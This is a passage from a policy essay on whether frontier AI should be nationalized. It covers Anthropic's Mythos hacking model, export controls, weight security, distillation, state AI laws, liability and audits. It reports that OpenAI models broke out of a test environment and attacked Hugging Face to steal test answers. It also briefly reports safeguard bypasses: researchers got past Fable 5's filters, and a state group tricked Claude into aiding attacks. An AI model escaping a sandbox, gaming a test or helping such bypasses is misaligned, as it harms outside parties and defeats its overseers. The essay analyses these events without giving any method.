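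A share of revenue can weaken security, because the government then earns money from something it ought to restrict. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The licenses were meant to keep useful chips out of China, but an official who wanted to block the sales on security grounds now had to justify the lost revenue as well as answer Nvidia's objections. A government stake in Nvidia would create the same conflict for all its exports, and a stake in a lab would create it for every decision to delay a dangerous model.

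Sanders's plan differs because it includes voting rights. He says he fears that AI smarter than humans could act independently with catastrophic results, and he wants the public to be able to slow it down. His commissioners could try to do that, which is relevant to the safety and command parts of the premise but not to theft. But a safety law could let a regulator stop a dangerous model without the government taking any shares, and it would cover companies too small or too new for the fund to own.

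## Claude Mythos and the handling of dangerous capabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Aschenbrenner had argued that private companies couldn't guard such a model or keep others from getting it. The case is therefore the best test so far of the security premise's claims about theft and proliferation.

### What Mythos could do

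Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash it or take over the computer. Finding such a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, used to require a skilled specialist. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

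A company has reasons to exaggerate what its product can do, so outside tests matter. The best is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

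But the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack a small, badly defended network once someone had given it access. It remained unclear whether Mythos could break into a well-defended bank.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a security expert who wants public control of AI, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The British results count against him, as do scores on CyberGym, a standard hacking benchmark. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. Schneier also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. His complaint is fair, although publishing the details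 of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

### Who got access

Anthropic said it withheld the model because it had no safeguards reliable enough to block the dangerous uses, and because it wanted defenders to have time to repair their software before attackers got something similar. So it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. OpenAI was preparing a restricted release of a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

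Anthropic was also discussing the model's uses in attack and defense with US officials. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that by early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. If the reports are right, the government could use the country's most capable hacking model without owning any of the company that made it, even while fighting that company in court.

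By June the program had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stricter safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

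Since August, Mythos 5 has also run inside security products, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of these products receive suggested repairs or security alerts but can't ask the model for anything else. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions.

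This was a careful release, and in one respect it compares well with the government's record. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years to use it as a weapon, while Anthropic reported flaws to the people who could fix them. But on May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later it released one, describing its new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release." It had doubled the staff working on them, so the improvement may well have been real. But nobody outside the company had the final say, and the company stood to profit from deciding that the model was ready.

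Anthropic also decided whose software would become safer first. Most of the named partners were very large companies, and a small business that wasn't on the list had no one to appeal to. A government would have faced the same choice, though it might have had to defend its list to Congress.

### The voluntary review

The Trump administration responded to Mythos with a system for reviewing new models before their release. It nearly signed an order creating such a system in late May, but postponed it after inviting AI executives to the signing, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final version shortened the period to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials involved, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and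 Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Trump signed it on June 2. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process works like this:

1. The government develops a secret test of how well models can hack.
2. A developer can ask whether its new model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides.
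3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. As written, the order is one that a supporter of light regulation could accept.

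The fourth step deserves more suspicion. Early access to the best defensive tool is worth a lot to a bank or a software company, and officials now help decide who gets it. Stigler would have expected companies to lobby for access.

The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but the department manages the reviews. By October it had reviewed the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the budget of the department's testing center at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and roughly what one top researcher at a frontier lab can earn. The center's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and nobody has replaced him permanently. The center has stopped publishing its results.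 Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work. The administration finished the review rules in August but had not published them by September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Critics of a government AI project expect it to politicize research and hide its mistakes, and this small review already gives them some reason to worry about both.

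In late September six companies also signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The administration hasn't explained how it will check that the companies comply.

### How voluntary was it?

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's power to do this came from export law, not from the order, and the promise not to create a license didn't change that law.

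The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. They found a way to question Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could write the same code, including an older, much smaller Claude model and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help that they could also get from a model that is free to download. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this result, but anyone with the Amazon report can repeat the test. The company also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude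 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and four days later it lifted the controls. Although the executive order had said it would not require approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

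Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its models, a share of its computing power and staff to work on joint research. OpenAI had also agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had warned that the voluntary steps could become steps that companies feel obliged to take. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now think officials expect early access and regular consultation, and calls the arrangement soft nationalization. That term seems fair for June, when the government stopped a release. It fits the government's review of models less well when a company can decline.

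Critics of nationalization have taken different positions on these events. David Sacks, who attacked Sanders's plan for public ownership, belongs to a group in the administration that worries about slower development and about rules that reduce competition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, belongs to the same group, which shows that someone can oppose regulating AI companies and still want to give them orders. Huddleston and DeHaven's proposal to stop agencies from picking winners through export controls or informal pressure would rule out some of the government's actions in June. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, was glad the government had lifted the ban but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

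Market liberals have good reason to accept the review as written and oppose the June 12 order. A government that tests a model for 30 days learns what its own networks will face, and it can do that without choosing the company's research or customers. The order had no published standard for how dangerous a model must be, so a company couldn't have known in advance how to comply. A complaint from one large company was enough to prompt it. Anthropic now wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. A follower of Stigler would want to know who drafts them, since Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a proposed standard for judging such bypasses.

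### The cryptography findings

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 were a harder test of private restraint than Mythos. An update can fix a flaw in one program, but these weaknesses are mathematical, so fixing them means replacing the encryption everywhere.

The companies told the government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA then urged an immediate move to newer encryption on December 2, and eight large technology companies backed it that day. The warnings still caused confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on the newer kind of encryption. Rumors spread that AI had nearly solved a famous problem on which much of modern encryption depends, and Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement on Saturday was partly meant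 to calm people.

In that statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption. They also plan to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Most organizations have fewer engineers than these two and will probably take longer, so the details have to stay secret for quite a while.

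Withholding the method helps, but it can't hide that a method exists. Knowing that a problem has a solution often saves mathematicians years of work. The warning therefore gave rivals a reason to look for the method, as well as giving defenders a reason to hurry. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because defenders wouldn't replace working encryption without being told why.

It is hard to see what a government project would have done better here. The NSA knew early, and it publicly urged people to make the change that would render the flaw useless to spies. Both companies behaved well, but the executive order didn't require either of them to report anything, so the public was relying on their judgment.

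### Could a company keep its weights from a state?

The standard way to describe how well a lab protects its model comes from RAND, a policy research organization. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, described five security levels. Each should stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
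| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top priority | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

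Aschenbrenner is worried about the last row, SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It would involve isolated research networks, special hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

That last measure works because a model is far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a secure machine can send out only one megabyte per second. Copying the model would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, which gives the guards time to notice. An honest user who asks for a page of text needs only a few thousandths of a megabyte.

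When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted limits of this kind along with more than a hundred other security controls. But its policy was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers without state backing, and it explicitly excluded state programs that target the company with new methods or by recruiting an insider. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view of SL5 as an example of something a company could not achieve alone. The December statement said that both companies had tightened security around their best models, but not how. So these companies haven't shown that they could stop a determined state, and the most candid of their documents is quite close to Aschenbrenner's view.

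The known thefts are less dramatic than the one he feared. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read internal discussions at OpenAI the year before and that the company hadn't informed the FBI. That is a poor precedent for relying on firms to warn the government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese firms. The clearest leak of weights was in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after the company gave it to approved researchers.

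None of these involved the weights of a leading company's best secret model, but such a theft could go unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never know, and a company that does know may prefer not to tell its customers.

A government project could prosecute spies, but it would still have to build the protection that RAND thought nobody had yet. There is a strong case for letting security agencies help companies reach SL4 and SL5, and a classical liberal who accepts public spending on defense can support it. The companies would have to accept slower research, and a company in a race may not do that unless its rivals have to as well. A common security requirement is better justified than most regulation because the damage from a theft falls mainly on people outside the company.

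### Copying without stealing

A rival can also learn from a model by asking it questions and training its own model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs much less than discovering everything independently.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even perfect security for the weights would not have prevented this, because the questions came in the same way as paying customers' questions.

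Hackers can also misuse a model through accounts, without stealing its weights. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had persuaded the model that they were doing legitimate security tests.

The Project would have a real advantage if it sold nothing to the public, because foreign companies could not copy its models' answers and foreign hackers could not open accounts. Mythos shows that a private company can get some of the same protection by limiting who uses its most dangerous model and what the model will output. But a company eventually needs customers, and others can query any model it sells to the public. The Project would have the same problem once it allowed the civilian uses that Aschenbrenner promised.

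### Models that nobody can recall

When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off the same day. The maker of an open-weight model can't do that, because other people have copies on their own machines. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little more.

The best open-weight models now come from China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and later put the average gap between Chinese and American models at seven months. The real gaps may be longer, because developers who are behind can train for benchmarks that already exist. Still, if the estimated gaps held, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would have been due between July and November 2026.

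Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4. By early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for the previous version.

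A Chinese company voluntarily made its product less dangerous, which few people on either side of the American argument had predicted. The change removed only about a sixth of what the model had gained since the last version. Hacking is mostly programming and persistence, and a model that is good at both will pick up much of the rest. Leaving material out of the training data may work better for specialized knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data and found that extensive further training didn't bring the knowledge back. But the model could still use such information when it was supplied.

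Even if a US government project had owned every American lab and guarded them all perfectly, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Washington can try to slow Chinese developers with chip controls or persuade Beijing to restrict what they publish, but neither requires owning a lab. Heavy intervention at home may even help the competition. The Cairo Review argues that each new use of government leverage over American models makes open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear suddenly losing access.

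Private restraint can't stop foreign releases either, but it can give defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how much they repair in that time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In a separate search of open-source software, outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were confirmed as serious. But the software's maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

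VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* reports that by September, five months after the launch, maintainers had received roughly 2,500 findings of all kinds and fixed 202. Some fixes probably go uncounted. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fix their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used one of its ordinary public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

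Open-source maintainers need money and help more than another list of flaws. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for them. The June executive order directed the Treasury to organize a clearinghouse to check reported flaws, rank them by urgency and help distribute fixes. Much of this software is free, and nobody earns enough from it to pay for securing it, so even a fairly strict classical liberal can see a case for public money.

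## Competition under light rules

Critics of nationalization mostly want several companies to compete under light rules. They still have to say what should happen when a company builds something dangerous, and they disagree about what the rules should be. Some would add almost nothing to existing law, while others want supervisors who know an AI lab as well as bank examiners know a bank.

### How much law the critics would accept

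Adam Thierer would add the fewest new rules. For more than a decade he has argued for "permissionless innovation," under which people may try new technologies by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. Courts would apply existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products to AI companies as they do to everyone else. He makes an exception where there is a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. Supporters of a government project think they have made that case, so his principle doesn't settle the dispute. It also depends on people being able to learn from a harm after it happens, which is much easier with a faulty product than with a pandemic.

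Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, would add clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. Stout thinks the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them, so the law should focus on access. For example, companies might check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive features, as banks do with new clients, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. These checks are a sensible way to deal with criminals, but they do less about a model that causes harm no customer intended.

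Many market-oriented writers also accept a duty to disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A Hoover Institution working paper expresses doubt that governments can control models before release and favors transparency, accountability and stronger defenses. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, by Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute, is less supportive of disclosure, warning that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and cost a lot to prepare.

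Others care most about uniform national rules. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that Congress should govern how companies develop frontier models and states should govern how people use them. The Supreme Court has let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, but Frazier points out that farmers can build separate pens for the California market. No lab can afford to train a separate model for each state, he argues, so one state's rules on training would bind everyone.

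That is a good argument against a state law that dictates how to train a model. It is weaker against a disclosure law, because a company can publish the same report in every state. Classical liberals also have a reason to want several states trying different rules, the same reason they want several labs trying different methods.

The Trump administration has mostly pursued uniformity by opposing state laws. A December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). One frontier developer proposed writing the state laws into federal law before overriding them, which the Institute for Security and Technology's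 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." If Washington overrides the state laws without doing that, only general law remains, which is the outcome Thierer favors.

Dean Ball, who opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, would go furthest. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. An AI supervisor could examine how a lab tests its models, guards the weights and controls the systems it uses internally, much as bank examiners review how a bank manages its risks without approving each loan. A rule that applied only to released products would miss those internal systems.

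Ball would use the Defense Production Act only to get computing power in an emergency. In a March 2026 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he said the government should move to the front of the queue, as it could for a rocket launch, without changing who owns the company. Under the White House AI plan he drafted, the Pentagon was to arrange this priority with cloud companies in advance. But in 2024 Ball warned that giving the government permanent priority for chips came close to command and control. Emergency priority differs from permanent priority only if the emergency ends, and Higgs's history suggests writing an end date into the law.

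Bank supervision is also heavier than it sounds. A bank needs a charter to open, and it accepts supervision in return for deposit insurance and emergency loans. Supervision can still fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although examiners had found many of its problems, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had been too slow to make the bank fix them. An AI supervisor would also face the pressure that Posner expected wherever an agency oversees a single industry.

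### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have already passed light rules for frontier AI, and Illinois has followed with a similar law. The first two currently compare like this:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
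| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law requires a license. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard. A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply if it publishes and follows the plan.

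California and New York both considered stricter laws than the ones they adopted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that its replacement, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's legislature voted to bar the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

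New York's law is light now, but it gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The regulator could make the law much stricter without another legislative vote.

The fines alone won't make anyone careful. A million-dollar fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full requirements, and far less for OpenAI. Disclosure has to work indirectly, by letting customers and insurers compare the published plans and helping people harmed by a model show in court that the company broke its promises.

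In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 AI agents took part. A state official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, so the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says narrowing the law was a mistake.

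SB 53's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the same condition applies to the theft of model weights. A spy could copy a company's best model without the company having to report the theft under that clause, which is a surprising omission for anyone worried about China. Europe's rules have a similar weakness. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report another incident in May, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty was unclear.

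*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for better laws, and agrees that the state needs to hear about more incidents. In September Newsom told state agencies to recommend whether to add mandatory audits, resident auditors and kill switches. A libertarian could fairly reply that this is how light rules become heavy ones. But the state would be responding to a real attack, and a market liberal can support a duty to report thefts and break-ins without supporting all the other measures.

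### When the harm is bigger than the company

Liability is the market liberal's main alternative to regulation. If a company always had to pay for the damage its models caused, it would spend money on safety as long as each extra dollar prevented more than a dollar of expected damage. No official would need to know which precautions work best, because the company would have a financial incentive to find out.

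Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Ball gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. Suppose a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company could pay for at most 16 percent of the damage, so the other 84 percent wouldn't affect its decisions.

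Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of this attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents 0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the company only 0.005 × $800 billion = $4 billion, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. Anthropic is worth more now. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November, which would raise the saving to about $9 billion, still less than the precaution costs. The company also doesn't hold that value in cash, and its share price would collapse on the day of the attack.

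Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters. An insurer with its own money at risk would inspect the lab and charge a careless company more. But the broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in total at the end of 2024. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base prices, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has made its members exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks from ordinary cyber policies. The Price-Anderson Act dealt with the same problem for nuclear power by capping liability, but a cap gives owners less reason to worry about a large accident.

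The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that a company would pay for the risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face attack looks like a good candidate for such damages. But a jury would have to guess how likely a disaster had been, and Ball despises having judges and juries second-guess how companies design their software.

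Even a perfect liability rule would leave gaps. When a criminal misuses a product, courts often blame the criminal rather than the maker. An American victim would struggle to collect from a Chinese company that had published its model's weights. Liability also does nothing useful after a war. It suits everyday harms from AI much better than the harms in the security premise, so a classical liberal who takes the security harms seriously needs some rule that applies before they happen.

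### Auditors and boards

One such rule would have private auditors check AI companies, as accountants check their books. California's SB 813 makes these audits voluntary. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that the state will approve independent organizations to assess AI developers, and that an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit. A careful company thus gets a modest legal benefit from being audited.

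Stout doubts that such auditors would stay independent, because the companies they assess would pay them. Credit-rating agencies were paid the same way before 2008, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. Stout adds that the auditors would need licenses and the power to demand secret information, so the state would still be involved.

Paying auditors differently may solve much of this. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring pollution,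 and few people outside the labs know how to do it, but the incentives are similar.

The White House is also relying on auditors. The "super intelligence" task force that Trump created in the fall of 2026 has 120 days to advise him on AI policy. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete. He and other officials think securities law allows outside audits and direct reports to company boards to replace much government oversight. If auditors warned a board that a model was unsafe and the company told investors it was safe, shareholders could sue for fraud.

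That threat is real, but securities law protects investors, not bystanders. A company can comply by disclosing a danger and then going ahead anyway. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that AI might cause human extinction, which helped the sale comply with the law but did nothing to make its models safer.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

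The FRONTIER Act began as the lightest proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted to suspend state AI laws for three years. Trahan's revised version drops the suspension but still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is a form of soft nationalization, and it would give the leading labs the kind of barrier against newcomers that Stigler described.

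The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most interesting to a market liberal because it combines the most liberal idea, making developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, with the least liberal one, putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The liability rule closely fits the Hugging Face attack. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rules would first apply to models that could handle tasks 32 times as long.

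A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* attacked it in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The objection in the headline is serious, since a law against something that doesn't exist yet has to describe its early signs, and models that people already use may show some of them.

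In July, Katherine Mangu-Ward had made a broader case for competition in *Reason*, arguing against Sanders's plan for a 50 percent public stake. She recalled that many people in the 2010s wanted to regulate Facebook as a public utility because they thought its dominance would last. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. Many of those teenagers moved to Instagram, which Facebook's owner had bought, so the example is weaker than it looks, but it still shows how badly officials might guess which companies will matter. The example is about excessive corporate power, though, and doesn't answer the ban's concern with dangerous products, since competition can replace a dominant company with a better one without making either safe.

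### The quarrel over Dean Ball

In spring 2026, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called in the New York Times for Congress to require AI companies to have their safety claims audited by independent experts under government oversight. Some of Ball's former allies in effective accelerationism, or "e/acc," a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, called him a turncoat.

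The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* disagreed with him, arguing that audits have fixed costs, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can easily pay and "a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin" can't. It also asked where the auditors would come from, since most of the experts work for the same few companies or for organizations those companies fund, and pointed out that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

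The question about experts is a good one. The small team is less of a problem, because a law could exempt companies with under $500 million in revenue, as California and New York do from their main duties. The cost would then fall on a growing company as it reached the threshold, which is a smaller but real disadvantage. The Dossier also called the threats from AI "entirely hypothetical," a claim that became hard to defend after the Hugging Face attack a few months later.

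Ball also has an interest to declare, since he started work at OpenAI on July 6, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). This is not the interest The Dossier suspected. He had published his main arguments before he started, and they don't depend on who employs him.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic risk, partly because of the gap in liability and partly because defense is the state's job. His main reason is that he expects the security agencies to try to keep frontier AI for themselves once they understand what it can do. He argues that libertarians who deny the danger only delay this, and will have no plan to offer when it happens. He would rather create private institutions between the state and the labs now, while people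 who distrust the state can still help design them. He quotes Tyler Cowen's view that governments should get "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control."

The export order of June 2026 fits Ball's prediction quite well, since officials with no agreed procedure used the strongest tool they had. A follower of Higgs would worry that officials would start with a small oversight body and expand it in the next emergency. Both could be right. But officials already have the Defense Production Act and export controls, so refusing to create an audit system would still leave them with these cruder powers.

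Classical liberals usually say that free enterprise makes everyone richer and that state interference leads toward tyranny. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* points out that AI executives themselves now talk about a permanent underclass, and that many of them have absorbed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton," a single agency that makes the decisions for the whole world. If private companies are building a singleton, leaving them alone could produce the tyranny that liberals fear.

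Ball answered that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which people at the time had good reason to oppose but which turned out well in the end. He acknowledges the uncertainty, but his comparison would not reassure someone who thinks AI is different.

The essay's argument is strong against people who think liberalism means leaving businesses alone. It is weaker against a follower of Locke, who can oppose a company about to rule the world for the same reason he opposes an absolute king. He does need a way to tell when a company is getting close to that point, and disclosure and outside inspection are the least intrusive ways to find out. So Ball's position looks to me more like an application of classical liberalism than a betrayal of it.

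### Does competition reward caution?

Aschenbrenner argued that labs in a race can't be careful without falling behind. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

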